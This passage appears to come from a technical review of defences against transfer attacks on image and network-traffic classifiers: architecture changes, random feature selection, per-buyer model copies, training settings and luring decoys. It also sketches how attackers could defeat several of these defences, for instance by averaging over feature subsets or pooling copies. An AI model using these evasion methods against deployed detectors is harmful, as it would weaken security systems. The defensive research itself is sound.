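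Li and colleagues tested four attack algorithms with three architectures: the three-layer and nine-layer forensic networks and VGG-16. For median filtering, when the source and target had different architectures, the success rate on the target rose from 0–27% at confidence $c = 0$ to 84–97% at the highest confidence. When the photographs differed too, it rose from at most 2.6% to 78–86%.

In the earlier resizing experiments, Barni and colleagues attacked the nine-layer network from the three-layer one, with the same photo collection, and succeeded 0.2% of the time. Li and colleagues succeeded 66.2% of the time on the same pair of architectures, using I-FGSM with $c = 50$. Their attack did better because it pushed the image deeper into the wrong class, even though its perturbations were slightly smaller, with a root-mean-square change of about 2.0 grey levels instead of 2.5.

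Higher confidence did not always help this much. Resizing attacks from VGG-16 on the three-layer network succeeded only 52% to 64% of the time, even with changes of roughly six to nine grey levels. Attacks from the nine-layer network on the three-layer one never succeeded much more than 20% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to a nearly vanishing gradient, which leaves the attacker without a useful direction to follow. Very high confidence could also make attacks fail, because some images moved so far that they crossed the target's decision boundary twice and were classified correctly again.

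In forensics, changing the class definitions may be more effective than changing the architecture. *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) finds that common attacks fail to transfer between networks that have the same architecture and training data but sort the images into different classes. A defender could make that change without designing a new network, but given what Li and colleagues found, it would need to withstand high-confidence attacks before anyone relied on it.

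### The reply in network traffic

Nowroozi, Ghelichkhani and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to network traffic again in *Unscrambling the Rectification of Adversarial Attacks Transferability across Computer Networks*. They used convolutional networks with nine and three layers and two new datasets, CIC and UNSW. After finding an adversarial example, their method pushes it farther from the source network's decision boundary while keeping the perturbation within a limit. Success rates on the target now ranged from 41% to 100% when the architecture, the data or both differed.

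At first sight, this overturns the 2021 results, but several details make the comparison unreliable:

- The published algorithm takes the target network as an input and checks the target's answer while it searches for a perturbation. An attacker who does this is querying the target, and the result is no longer a pure transfer attack.
- Both datasets are collections of network traffic that the researchers converted with the same tool, so source and target now perform much more similar tasks.
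- There is no run of the ordinary attacks on the new networks. The improvement is measured against the 2021 study, which used different data.
- The threshold for a successful transfer fell from 50% to 40%.

Larger perturbations don't explain the difference either. The 2021 I-FGSM attacks on device traffic changed values by about 21 or more on a scale of 255 but almost never transferred between the two architectures. In 2023, I-FGSM changed values by only 2 to 3 and transferred between architectures 41% to 88% of the time. The data, the position of the attacked samples relative to the decision boundary and the feedback from the target could all have contributed to the difference. The high success rates in 2023 make it unsafe to rely on a mismatch between two convolutional networks, but they don't show how often an attacker without access to the target would succeed.

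### Convolutional networks and transformers

Using nine layers instead of fifteen is a modest change. Researchers have studied a larger one, switching between convolutional networks and vision transformers, in much more detail. A convolutional network builds its representation of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and uses self-attention to relate every patch to every other one from the first layer on.

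In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) measured how well attacks transferred in both directions between pairs of models. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both models labelled correctly, ran three attacks on the source model and reported the result of the most successful one. The perturbation budget was about 8/255 on CIFAR and 16/255 on ImageNet. The table shows one pair, a large transformer called ViT-L-16 and a convolutional network from the Big Transfer (BiT) family.

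| Direction of the attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network to transformer | 5.7% | 15.5% | 11.8% |
| Transformer to convolutional network | 42.5% | 47.6% | 34.3% |

These gaps may not be due to architecture alone. Mahmood and colleagues also found little transfer between BiT models and ordinary ResNets, although both are convolutional. BiT models are pretrained on a very large image collection, which may account for some of the protection. Mamede and colleagues found that pretraining also mattered for their deepfake detectors.

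Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, reduced this problem by starting with six models pretrained on the same images. They retrained only the last layer of each for a new task, then attacked with PGD and a small budget of 4/255, using only images that all six classified correctly. They gave each model two scores, one combining the success rates of attacks made on it and tested against the other five, and one combining the success rates of attacks made on the other five and tested against it. On CIFAR-100, the normalised scores were as follows.

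| Model type | Strength as a source | Vulnerability as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (ViT) | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Three hybrids, average | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Two convolutional networks, average | 0.59 | 0.96 |

The study recommends transformers as the default choice against transfer attacks. But it includes only one ViT, so it never tests a ViT against attacks from another ViT. The LSTM experiment has the same gap. One of the hybrids, DeiT, contains no convolutions and counts as a hybrid because it learned from a convolutional teacher. Its results still fell between those of the two pure types, which suggests that training matters as well as architecture. The protection also depends on the small perturbation budget. At 8/255, many of the attacks succeeded 100% of the time.

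Other studies also found that attacks from convolutional networks transfer poorly to transformers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports low transfer in that direction and more in the other, and in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023), transformers were the hardest targets for convolutional sources. Results for attacks from transformers on convolutional networks are less consistent. The 2023 evaluation found that such attacks generally transfer poorly too, and *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) gives an example in which a transformer was a worse source than VGG-19 for attacking a ResNet. A defender therefore can't assume that a convolutional network is safe from attacks made with transformers, though transformers aren't always the attacker's best source.

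### Attacks built to cross the gap

Most of these measurements use standard attacks designed for convolutional networks, which researchers soon adapted to transformers. The attack in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* treats the layers of a single transformer as an ensemble of classifiers and attacks them together, which improved transfer to both convolutional networks and other transformers. The attack in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) ignores the gradients that pass through the attention mechanism and perturbs only some of the patches at each step. Both changes reduce overfitting to the source model. The attack transferred well to convolutional networks, and the paper concludes that the two families learn more similar features than their designs suggest.

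Some of the gap remained in later comparisons. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) includes results for TGR, an established attack, with a ViT as the source. TGR fooled five other transformers 53% of the time on average and four undefended convolutional networks 31% of the time. But a target's family is only a rough guide to how well an attack will transfer. Visformer, grouped with the transformers in this comparison, was fooled 30.6% of the time, less often than the convolutional Inception-v3 (37.3%).

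The gap is much smaller for an attack designed to cross it. With a DeiT source and a budget of 16/255, the attack in *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) succeeded on average 95.3% of the time against transformers and 93.6% of the time against all targets, including convolutional networks. That budget is four times the one Li, Domico and colleagues used, so the figures don't show how well the attack would work with a smaller one.

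An attacker can also choose a better source model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that adversarially trained sources produce stronger transfer attacks than ordinarily trained ones, in both directions between convolutional networks and transformers. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) combines four transformer sources and tests the resulting attacks on eight convolutional networks. Tests across architecture families have since become routine. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), for example, builds its attacks on ResNet-50 and VGG-19 and includes three transformers among its targets. A defender who switched to a transformer in 2021 avoided the attacks of the time, but newer attacks are designed and tested to transfer across architectures.

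### Difference or secrecy

Changing a target's architecture could protect it because the new network is harder to fool, or because the attacker prepared for a different one. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) separate these possibilities by testing a defence against several attackers. One knows everything, one copies the original classifier without knowing about the defence, and one doesn't know the architecture. They point out that a system that withstands the fully informed attacker does not rely on security through obscurity.

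Attacks crafted on the BiT network fooled an ImageNet transformer only 11.8% of the time, but white-box PGD with the same budget reduced its accuracy to 0%. The low transfer rate therefore reflected how much the transformer differed from BiT. An attacker without the target's weights can reduce that difference by crafting attacks on a similar transformer. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* finds that attacks transfer well between transformers of similar design but different sizes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* reports extremely high transfer between transformers that cut images into patches of the same size.

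Mahmood and colleagues also tried to use the low transfer between families as a defence by combining a transformer and a BiT model in one ensemble. The ensemble was very robust to black-box attacks and lost no clean accuracy. They then broke it with a white-box attack that blends the gradients of both members. So some perturbations fool both kinds of network, even though an attack on one kind seldom finds them. An attacker who knows that the target combines the two could look for such perturbations using private copies of both.

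The difference is real, but most of its protection depends on the attacker not knowing which architecture the target uses. This is hard to keep secret in practice because there are only a few popular families of architecture. Even if a company never reveals which one it uses, an attacker who can submit several images can try one source model from each family, or craft images against all of the source models together.

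Changing the architecture helps most when the attacker has a single attempt, a small perturbation budget and source models from a different architecture family than the target. Results on resizing detection suggest that it may also help when networks can solve the task using different evidence. It makes sense as an extra layer of defense if the new network is just as accurate, since the defender then loses little when the attacker finds out about the change. The LSTM study doesn't establish that the change is worth making for network traffic, even as an extra layer, because it reports neither the LSTM's clean accuracy nor an attack from another LSTM.

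## Random features and altered training settings

A defender can also keep the convolutional network and hide which of its internal features the final decision uses. Nowroozi and colleagues proposed this in 2022, in the paper where they rejected MPA fine-tuning, and called it feature randomisation. The idea comes from image forensics. In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) built detectors of edited photographs that use a random subset of the available measurements. An attacker who doesn't know the subset attacks a detector that uses all the measurements, and the resulting image may not fool the real detector.

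### A secret subset

The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of small grids of numbers. A flatten layer writes these out as one long list, which the remaining layers use to choose a label. In the tests on network traffic, the list had 1,728 entries for the shallow network and 3,200 for the deep one. Each entry is a feature. The defence works as follows:

1. Train the convolutional network as usual.
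2. Run training records through it and save their feature lists. Nowroozi and colleagues used 120,000 records, half of them malicious.
3. Draw a random set of positions in the list and keep it secret.
4. Train a support vector machine (SVM) on the values at those positions.
5. In use, run each new record through the convolutional layers, pick out the same positions and let the SVM decide.

The experiments used subsets of 5, 10, 30, 50, 200 and 400 features, as well as the full list, with 50 subsets drawn and 50 SVMs trained for each subset size. Clean accuracy averaged about 96% on both networks for nearly every size. Even five features gave 95.1% on the shallow network and 93.8% on the deep one, so the defence reduces clean accuracy very little. These results also mean that the features contain largely the same information, which could help an attacker who doesn't know the subset.

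Using a random subset of features can stop an attack that barely crosses the decision boundary. Consider a hypothetical linear classifier that adds up 1,000 features and labels a record malicious if the total is positive. An attack lowers the total from 10 to −0.1. A classifier that uses a random tenth of the features gets −0.01 on average, but the total varies between subsets, with a standard deviation of, for example, 0.5. If the totals follow a bell curve, about half the subsets still label the record malicious. But if the attacker lowers the full total to −10, the average for a subset falls to −1, and only about 2% of subsets do.

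### Accuracy under attack

Nowroozi and colleagues tested the SVMs on malicious records that they had altered to fool the original convolutional networks. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the attacks. In the "own" columns, each SVM received features from the positions it was trained on. In the "mixed" columns, it received features from the positions of each of the 50 subsets in turn.

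| Features | Shallow, own | Shallow, mixed | Deep, own | Deep, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45–78% | 45–51% | 16–80% | 12–27% |
| 10 | 53–59% | 51–59% | 23–86% | 19–37% |
| 30 | 64–74% | 61–76% | 41–80% | 33–44% |
| 50 | 57–72% | 64–75% | 39–73% | 37–48% |
| 200 | 60–64% | 58–60% | 62–71% | 67–76% |
| 400 | 69–71% | 69–72% | 33–58% | 45–56% |
| All | under 1% | the same test | under 1% | the same test |

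With the full feature list, the SVMs missed almost every attacked record, so replacing the classifier gave no protection by itself. None of the paper's full-feature results supports its conclusion that a different architecture is sometimes enough to stop transfer.

Smaller subsets hide more features but do not always protect better. On the deep network, 200 features worked best, while 5 and 400 both let most samples of some attacks through. A defender would have to find the right size by trial, and the best size against known attacks may not be best against new ones.

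The results also probably cover fewer distinct attacks than they list, because the FGSM and I-FGSM rows for the shallow network seem to come from the same samples. FGSM made far larger changes than I-FGSM on that network, yet the reported accuracies for the two differ by at most 0.01 points at every subset size.

An earlier study, *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors* (Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2019), shows more clearly when the method helps. It used similar networks to detect three kinds of photo editing, and tested both an SVM and a retrained version of the network's own final layers. The table shows some of the results for the retrained layers.

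| Task, network and attack | Accuracy under attack, all features | Accuracy under attack, 30 features | Clean accuracy, all → 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing, shallow, I-FGSM | 0.6% | 43.4% | 98.0% → 97.0% |
| Contrast enhancement, shallow, L-BFGS | 35.1% | 64.7% | 80.5% → 80.1% |
| Median filtering, shallow, PGD | 81.9% | 79.7% | 99.0% → 96.8% |
| Resizing, deep, L-BFGS | 81.2% | 70.7% | 100% → 92.7% |

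Randomly selecting features helped most where the attack would otherwise have transferred. In the last two rows, retraining the final layers on part of the original data had already stopped most of the attack, and discarding features made the detector worse. Barni and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is unnecessary in such cases.

### Features from the wrong positions

Both tests use the same attacked records, because the attacks ran on the original network and made no use of the subset's positions. The tests differ in the input to the defender's own SVM, which in the mixed test receives values it was never trained to handle, as if a credit-scoring program were given a customer's age in place of their income. Nowroozi and colleagues nonetheless present the mixed test as an attack by someone who knows the subset's size but not its positions, and the other test as an attack by someone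 who knows both.

In a deployed system, the attacker submits a record and the system extracts the features from the positions its SVM was trained on, so the mixed test doesn't correspond to any attack. Its results are also hard to interpret, because an SVM given features from the wrong positions might call most records malicious, whether or not anyone has attacked them. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the SVMs flagged legitimate records when given the wrong positions, but the paper reports clean accuracy only for the right ones.

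The test with matching positions is the realistic one, but it represents an attacker who knows the convolutional network and doesn't know that the defence exists. An attacker who knew the positions could train their own SVM on them and attack the network and SVM together.

### What 60% means

The paper calls a model secure if it detects more than 60% of attacked samples, but gives no reason for that threshold. An attacker would still succeed up to 40% of the time. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, someone who sends ten malicious records has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one through. That might be tolerable where a single failed attempt exposes the attacker, but most networks receive malicious traffic all the time.

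The threshold also doesn't account for false alarms, since every attacked record is malicious. But half of the clean test records are legitimate, so an SVM with 96% clean accuracy wrongly flags at most 8% of the legitimate ones. The results with matching positions therefore can't come from SVMs that label everything malicious, as some of the MPA fine-tuned networks might have done.

The journal version by Nowroozi and colleagues adds experiments on another dataset, VIPPrint, and repeats the claim of over 60%.

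### Averaging over subsets

There are about 128 trillion ways to choose five features from 1,728, so an attacker can't expect to guess the right ones. They don't need to. They can draw $M$ subsets $K_1, \dots, K_M$ of their own, train a classifier $f_m$ on each, and look for one perturbation that works against all of them on average:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L\big(f_m(\phi(x+\delta)_{K_m}),\, y\big).$$

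Here $\phi(x+\delta)$ is the feature list of the perturbed input, and the subscript $K_m$ restricts it to the chosen positions. A perturbation that fools 50 random subsets has a good chance of fooling another, particularly if the features are as redundant as the clean accuracies suggest. Barni and colleagues left this attacker to future work in 2019, and the 2022 paper doesn't test it either.

The attack would not need much computation. Nowroozi and colleagues report that training 50 SVMs on an ordinary desktop processor took 12.5 hours with 30 features and about two days with 200. The attacker also needs the convolutional network or a good copy of it, but already has this in the existing tests.

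### A different copy for each buyer

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2021) does consider an averaging attacker, but makes models differ in another way. It studies a company that sells one classifier to many customers. A malicious buyer can query their own copy as much as they like, but gets only one or a few attempts against someone else's. For example, a driver might experiment on the vision system of their own car, then alter a road sign that another car of the same model will pass. If both cars run identical software, every adversarial example that fools one also fools the other.

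The seller could train a separate model for each buyer from different random starting points. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, this took about 3,800 seconds and 78 megabytes per copy. Zhang and colleagues propose altering a single trained model instead. Their best method adds a second function to the classifier's output:

$$M_i(x) = \frac{M(x) + R_i(x)}{\lVert M(x) + R_i(x)\rVert_1},$$

where $M$ is the original model, $M_i$ is buyer $i$'s copy, and $R_i$ depends on a secret key for that buyer. $R_i$ comes from digital watermarking. It measures how close the image lies to hidden patterns assigned to each class and raises the scores of the classes it is close to. This covers the smooth output of the original with steep bumps and holes, which Zhang and colleagues call attractors. An attacker's search tends to follow the steep slope to the nearest one, and another buyer's copy has its attractors elsewhere.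 Each new copy needs 2 kilobytes and no training, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 96.3% to 94.5%.

A variant that needs less computation adds part of each class's score to that of a randomly chosen partner class, with different partners for each buyer. The table shows how often adversarial examples that fooled one copy also fooled another. The attacks are Boundary, HopSkipJump and GeoDA, in that order, and the second dataset contains German traffic signs.

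| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5%, 5.8%, 27.0% | 5.4%, 7.0%, 7.8% |
| Partner classes | 22.7%, 34.0%, 20.5% | 7.9%, 19.8%, 12.1% |
| Attractors | 3.7%, 2.5%, 9.2% | 0.7%, 0.5%, 8.4% |
| Separate training and attractors | 3.7%, 2.5%, 5.3% | 0.7%, 0.1%, 2.3% |

Attractors matched or beat separate training in five of the six cases and did slightly worse against GeoDA on traffic signs. All three attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label. Examples made this way transfer badly, which is probably why separate training alone looks so effective here. A high-confidence attack would be a harder test.

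### Buyers who pool their copies

One person can buy several copies under different names. To test this, Zhang and colleagues assumed the buyer had fully reconstructed the copies, and ran DeepFool on the average of their outputs. Averaging cancels out much of what is specific to each copy. They kept only the adversarial examples that fooled every copy in the pool, then tried them on a new one. The success rate rose steadily with the number of copies in the pool.

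A follow-up, *Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023), found that this growth was roughly linear, so a buyer with enough copies would eventually succeed every time. Its modified defence makes the attractors strong when the gap between the model's two highest class scores is very small or very large, and weak in between. With this change, the same attack's success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies. In a second test, with a version of the Boundary attack that could handle at most ten copies, the success rate grew much more slowly than before, but Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether it would level off.

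The new version also made each copy harder to attack directly. HopSkipJump's success on the attacker's own copy of the CIFAR-10 model fell from 97.5% to 44.3%. Zhang and colleagues expect the changing attractors to keep the attack's search from making progress, which would be a form of gradient masking. An attacker could try to avoid this by training an ordinary, smoother source model on the labels that their copies return. All the copies contain the same original model, so a source that learned to imitate it might produce examples that fool every buyer's copy.

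### Training settings that reduce transfer

The least intrusive change is to train the same architecture on the same data with different settings. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* examines four settings. The learning rate is the size of each weight update, and momentum carries over part of the previous updates. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and the batch size is the number of images used for each update.

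The main experiments train ResNet-18, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 and vary one setting at a time. The transfer attack uses ten source models of various architectures at once and looks for perturbations in regions where the loss stays high, which should help them transfer. The query attack is Square, limited to 500 queries per image, and both attacks have a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the results of changing only the learning rate.

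| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

This is a large gain against transfer attacks from changing one setting, although it lowers clean accuracy by 12 points. Larger batches and weaker weight decay had similar but smaller effects, while momentum made almost no difference for a single model. The trade-off was much worse on ImageNet, where lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 21% but cut clean accuracy from 69% to 56%.

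The study also tests groups of models that average their outputs. Seven models trained on the full CIFAR-10 data with the default learning rate had 0% accuracy under the transfer attack. When each model instead trained on its own seventh of the data, accuracy under attack was 63%, and clean accuracy fell from 96% to 86%. Splitting the data raised accuracy under attack more than any change of learning rate did for a single model. The headline improvement of 64 points is for three models with split data, comparing a learning rate of 0.001 with the highest rates tested, which are above the default. An appendix to *Tuning for Two Adversaries* repeats the learning-rate experiment with MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. With five models trained on unevenly split data, accuracy under the transfer attack rose from 12% to 64%, while clean accuracy fell from 88% to 79%.

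### Why the learning rate matters

Training with a high learning rate tends to settle in wide, flat valleys of the loss, because the steps are too big to stay in a narrow one. A low learning rate can lead to sharper valleys. The study measures the loss as the image changes and finds that it is less smooth in models trained with low learning rates.

The study then argues from the TRS bound that a less smooth target should be safer from transfer attacks. The bound doesn't support this, because it rises as a model becomes less smooth. Any benefit has to come from the source and target gradients being less aligned. In the study's measurements, the cosine between the gradients of a default source and the target had a median of about 0.25 at high learning rates and approached zero at low ones. By the simple gradient formula, a cosine near zero would remove most of the damage from a small transferred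 perturbation.

### The price against query attacks

A query attacker doesn't depend on a source model's gradient, so the misalignment gives no protection, while the loss of smoothness does harm. If $c$ is the rise in loss needed to change the label, $g$ the gradient and $\sigma$ the largest curvature of the loss, the study uses an earlier result that a successful perturbation must have a size of at least

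$$\frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}.$$

With $c = 1$ and $\lVert g\rVert = 2$, raising $\sigma$ from 0.4 to 1.2 halves this guaranteed minimum from 0.4 to 0.2. In the single-model experiment, accuracy under the query attack also halved, from 26% at the highest learning rate in the table to 13% at the lowest.

The study looked for a compromise by testing 100 combinations of the four settings for each way of training the target. It scored each combination by clean accuracy and by the lower of the two accuracies under attack. The table compares some of the chosen settings with adversarial training.

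| Target | Clean accuracy | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Seven models, full data, tuned | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five models, split data, tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

For one model, the search left the learning rate close to the default and instead raised the batch size to 1,024 and weakened the weight decay. Adversarial training defended better against both attacks, and its clean accuracy was only 1 to 4 points lower than that of the tuned targets. The main argument for tuning is therefore that it takes less computation. The tuned models needed 41 passes through the data on average, compared with 186 for the default settings, while adversarial training can take up to 40 hours per model on a graphics card. The search itself needed 100 training runs per type of target, though a defender with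 a similar task might be able to reuse its results.

All ten source models in the transfer attack used the default settings. Training a target at a low learning rate may make it less like ordinary models and more like other models trained at a low rate. Adversarial training seems to have a similar effect. An attacker who suspected this could retrain their source models with the same settings, using no more compute than the defender.

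## The luring effect

Feature randomisation and altered training settings make the target differ from whatever source model the attacker uses. In *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm*, Bernhard, Moëllic and Dutertre (2020) instead try to choose the attacker's source model. They let the attacker probe a decoy that gives the same labels as the protected model on ordinary images but is vulnerable to different perturbations.

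The defender freezes the weights of a finished classifier $M$ and places a small neural network $P$ in front of it. $P$ turns an image into another image of the same size, so $M$ can process the result. The attacker can see only the combination $M(P(x))$, which serves as a decoy. The protected model is $M$ on its own, and its answers $M(x)$ stay hidden. MAPE, the cleaning defence of Liu and colleagues, also puts a network in front of a frozen classifier, but its users rely on the combination's answers, whereas luring uses the combination to mislead attackers.

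### Two aims

The conference version of the work, *Luring Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), gives $P$ two aims:

- Prediction neutrality: on an ordinary image $x$, the decoy and the protected model predict the same label, so $M(P(x)) = M(x)$.
- Adversarial luring: on an image $x'$ that fools the decoy, the two predict different labels, so $M(P(x')) \ne M(x')$. In the best case, $M$ still predicts the correct label $y$.

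A hypothetical linear example shows that both aims can hold at once. Suppose every image contains two faint patterns, $u$ and $v$, which both measure 0.1 in pictures of cats and −0.1 in pictures of dogs. $M$ uses only the second pattern. Its score is $10v$, and it predicts "cat" if the score is positive. $P$ overwrites the second pattern with a copy of the first, so the decoy's score is $10u$. The two scores are identical on ordinary pictures.

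An attacker may now change each pattern by up to 0.15. The decoy's gradient involves only $u$, so the attacker lowers $u$ in a cat picture from 0.1 to −0.05. The decoy's score falls from 1 to −0.5, so it predicts "dog". But $v$ hasn't changed, so $M$'s score stays at 1 and it still predicts "cat". $M$ is just as fragile as the decoy, since lowering $v$ by 0.15 would fool it, but an attacker who follows the decoy's gradient doesn't change $v$.

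Bernhard and colleagues explain luring in the same way, using Ilyas and colleagues' distinction between robust and non-robust features. If $M$ uses a feature $f(x)$, the decoy uses $f(P(x))$, and a perturbation that changes $f(P(x))$ does not necessarily change $f(x)$.

### The luring loss

$P$ could in principle learn such a separation in many ways. The method encourages it indirectly, by changing the order in which the decoy ranks the classes. A classifier gives every class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. For an image $x$, let $\alpha$ be the class that $M$ ranks first and $\beta$ the class that $M$ ranks second. Let $s_k$ be the decoy's score for class $k$, and let $c$ be the decoy's highest-scoring class other than $\alpha$. The loss is

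$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\lambda\,(s_\alpha - s_\beta) + \max(0,\; s_c - s_\alpha).$$

The first term rewards the decoy for a wide gap between its scores for the two classes $M$ ranks highest. The second term is zero as long as the decoy ranks $\alpha$ first. If another class scores higher than $\alpha$, the second term adds a penalty equal to the difference between their scores. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

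Suppose $M$ gives classes A, B and C the scores (5, 3, 1), so that $\alpha$ is A and $\beta$ is B. The decoy gives them (6, 2, 4). Its best class other than A is C, and with $\lambda = 1$ the loss is

$$-(6-2) + \max(0,\; 4-6) = -4.$$

If $P$ left the image unchanged, the decoy would have the same scores as $M$ and a loss of −2. The decoy that moves B from second place to last has a lower loss, so training favors it.

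An untargeted attack usually pushes an image towards the easiest wrong label. For $M$ this is B, which trails A by 2 points, but for the decoy it is C. Suppose the attacker finds a perturbation that takes 1.5 points from the decoy's score for A and adds them to C. The decoy's scores become (4.5, 2, 5.5), and it predicts C. If the perturbation shifts $M$'s scores by the same amounts, they become (3.5, 3, 2.5), and $M$ still predicts A.

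This doesn't always work. If the perturbation shifts $M$'s scores by twice as much, they become (2, 3, 4), and $M$ makes the same mistake as the decoy. If it instead lowers only $M$'s score for A, by 2.5 points, $M$ predicts B. Both models are then wrong, but a defender who compares their predictions will notice that they disagree.

The method needs at least three classes. With two, $\beta$ and $c$ are the same class, and the decoy minimizes both terms of the loss by agreeing with $M$ as confidently as possible. Nothing in the loss then pushes the decoy to rely on different features, so the method can't be applied directly to detectors that only distinguish malicious records from legitimate ones.

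### A slip in the definition

The definition of $c$ above differs slightly from the published one. The 2020 paper, which calls this class $b$, and the 2021 slides both define it as the class with the decoy's second-highest score. The two definitions pick the same class when the decoy ranks $\alpha$ first, but differ when it ranks $\alpha$ second, because the published one then picks $\alpha$ itself.

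In the example, suppose the decoy's scores are (4, 0, 6). It predicts C, which violates prediction neutrality. Under the published definition, the penalty is $\max(0, 4-4) = 0$ and the loss is −4, the same as for the decoy that predicted correctly. The penalty would be positive only if A fell to third place. If $c$ is instead the highest-scoring class other than A, the penalty is 2 and the loss rises to −2.

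The second reading is very probably intended. The slides call this term compulsory for prediction neutrality, but under the published definition it would not enforce neutrality in the most common failure, where one other class has just overtaken the right one. Anyone implementing the loss from the formula alone could easily get this wrong.

### Training the added network

Training needs images but no correct labels, because $M$ supplies the class rankings. It runs as follows:

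1. Freeze the weights of $M$.
2. Run a batch of ordinary images through $M$ and note its first and second choices for each.
3. Run the same images through $P$ and then through $M$ to get the decoy's scores.
4. Compute the average luring loss over the batch.
5. Pass the gradient of the loss back through $M$ and use it to update only the weights of $P$.
6. Repeat with the next batch.

If $\zeta$ stands for the weights of $P$ and $N$ for the number of training images, the defender solves

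$$\min_{\zeta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(x_j).$$

Unlike adversarial training or PubDef, luring never trains the network on perturbed images, so it can't overfit to one attack algorithm. But training changes the class ranking without checking that the decoy's adversarial examples fail on $M$, so the defender has to test that afterwards.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters because the first term has no lower limit. The decoy can always reduce its loss by widening the gap, even if it gets the label wrong. The table shows the loss for three possible decoys when $M$'s scores are (5, 3, 1).

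| Decoy's scores for A, B, C | Label | Loss with λ = 1 | Loss with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 (same as $M$) | A | −2 | −0.2 |
| 6, 2, 4 | A | −4 | −0.4 |
| 7, 0, 8 | C | −6 | 0.3 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the last decoy has the lowest loss even though it gives the wrong label, because its wide gap between A and B outweighs the penalty of 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it has the highest loss. Raising $\lambda$ therefore favours separation over agreement on ordinary images. The right value depends on the size of the scores and on how easily $P$ can move them, so a defender has to tune it for each model and dataset.

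### Two ways to use the decoy

One use is to detect attacks. The defender runs both models on every submitted image. The system returns the label if the models agree and otherwise rejects the image. This catches attacks that fool the decoy but not $M$, and those that fool the two differently. An attack gets through only if it makes both models give the same wrong label. Each image requires two passes through $M$ and one through $P$, more than twice the original computation.

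The system can't return $M$'s label when $M$ and the decoy disagree, because an attacker would then be querying the protected model itself and could ignore the decoy. But a rejection also reveals that the hidden model disagrees with the decoy.

In the other use, $M$ works in a secure system and the decoy is deployed elsewhere, where attackers are likely to probe it. An attacker experiments on the decoy until an image fools it, then submits that image to the secure system. The defender compares nothing here, so $M$ has to classify the image correctly by itself. If $M$ gives a wrong label that differs from the decoy's, the attacker still succeeds, unless they needed a particular label.

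### What the experiments measured

Bernhard and colleagues use several measures that match these uses. Two of them cover only the adversarial examples that fool the decoy:

- The disagreement rate (DR) is the share on which the decoy and $M$ give different labels.
- The inefficient adversarial examples rate (IAR) is the share that $M$ still classifies correctly.

IAR cannot exceed DR, because the two models disagree whenever the decoy is wrong and $M$ is right. DR minus IAR is the share of examples on which both models are wrong but predict different labels.

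Detection adversarial accuracy (DAC) covers all attacked images, including those that failed to fool the decoy. It counts an image as a success for the defender if the two models disagree or if $M$ is right:

$$\text{DAC} = 1 - \Pr\big(M(x') = M(P(x')) \ne y\big).$$

For example, suppose an attacker perturbs 100 images. Ten fool neither model, and 90 fool the decoy. Of those 90, $M$ classifies 45 correctly, gives 18 a different wrong label, and gives 27 the same wrong label as the decoy. DR is 63 out of 90, or 70%, and IAR is 45 out of 90, or 50%. $M$'s accuracy under attack is 55%, and DAC is 73%.

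DAC is the right measure for a system that compares the two models. If the secure system uses $M$ alone, the right measure is $M$'s accuracy under attack, because a high DAC does not show that $M$ classifies adversarial examples correctly.

### Three control designs

Putting any extra network in front of $M$ changes its gradient, so some attacks on the combination will fail on $M$ even without the luring loss. To separate the two effects, Bernhard and colleagues built three other combinations:

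- In the stack control, they retrained the whole combination, $M$ included, with the ordinary classification loss. The original $M$ remained the target.
- In the autoencoder control, they trained $P$ separately to reproduce its input image.
- In the imitation control, they trained $P$ so that the decoy's confidence scores matched $M$'s as closely as possible.

The most informative comparison is with the imitation control, which, like luring, trains for prediction neutrality but has no term that pushes the models apart.

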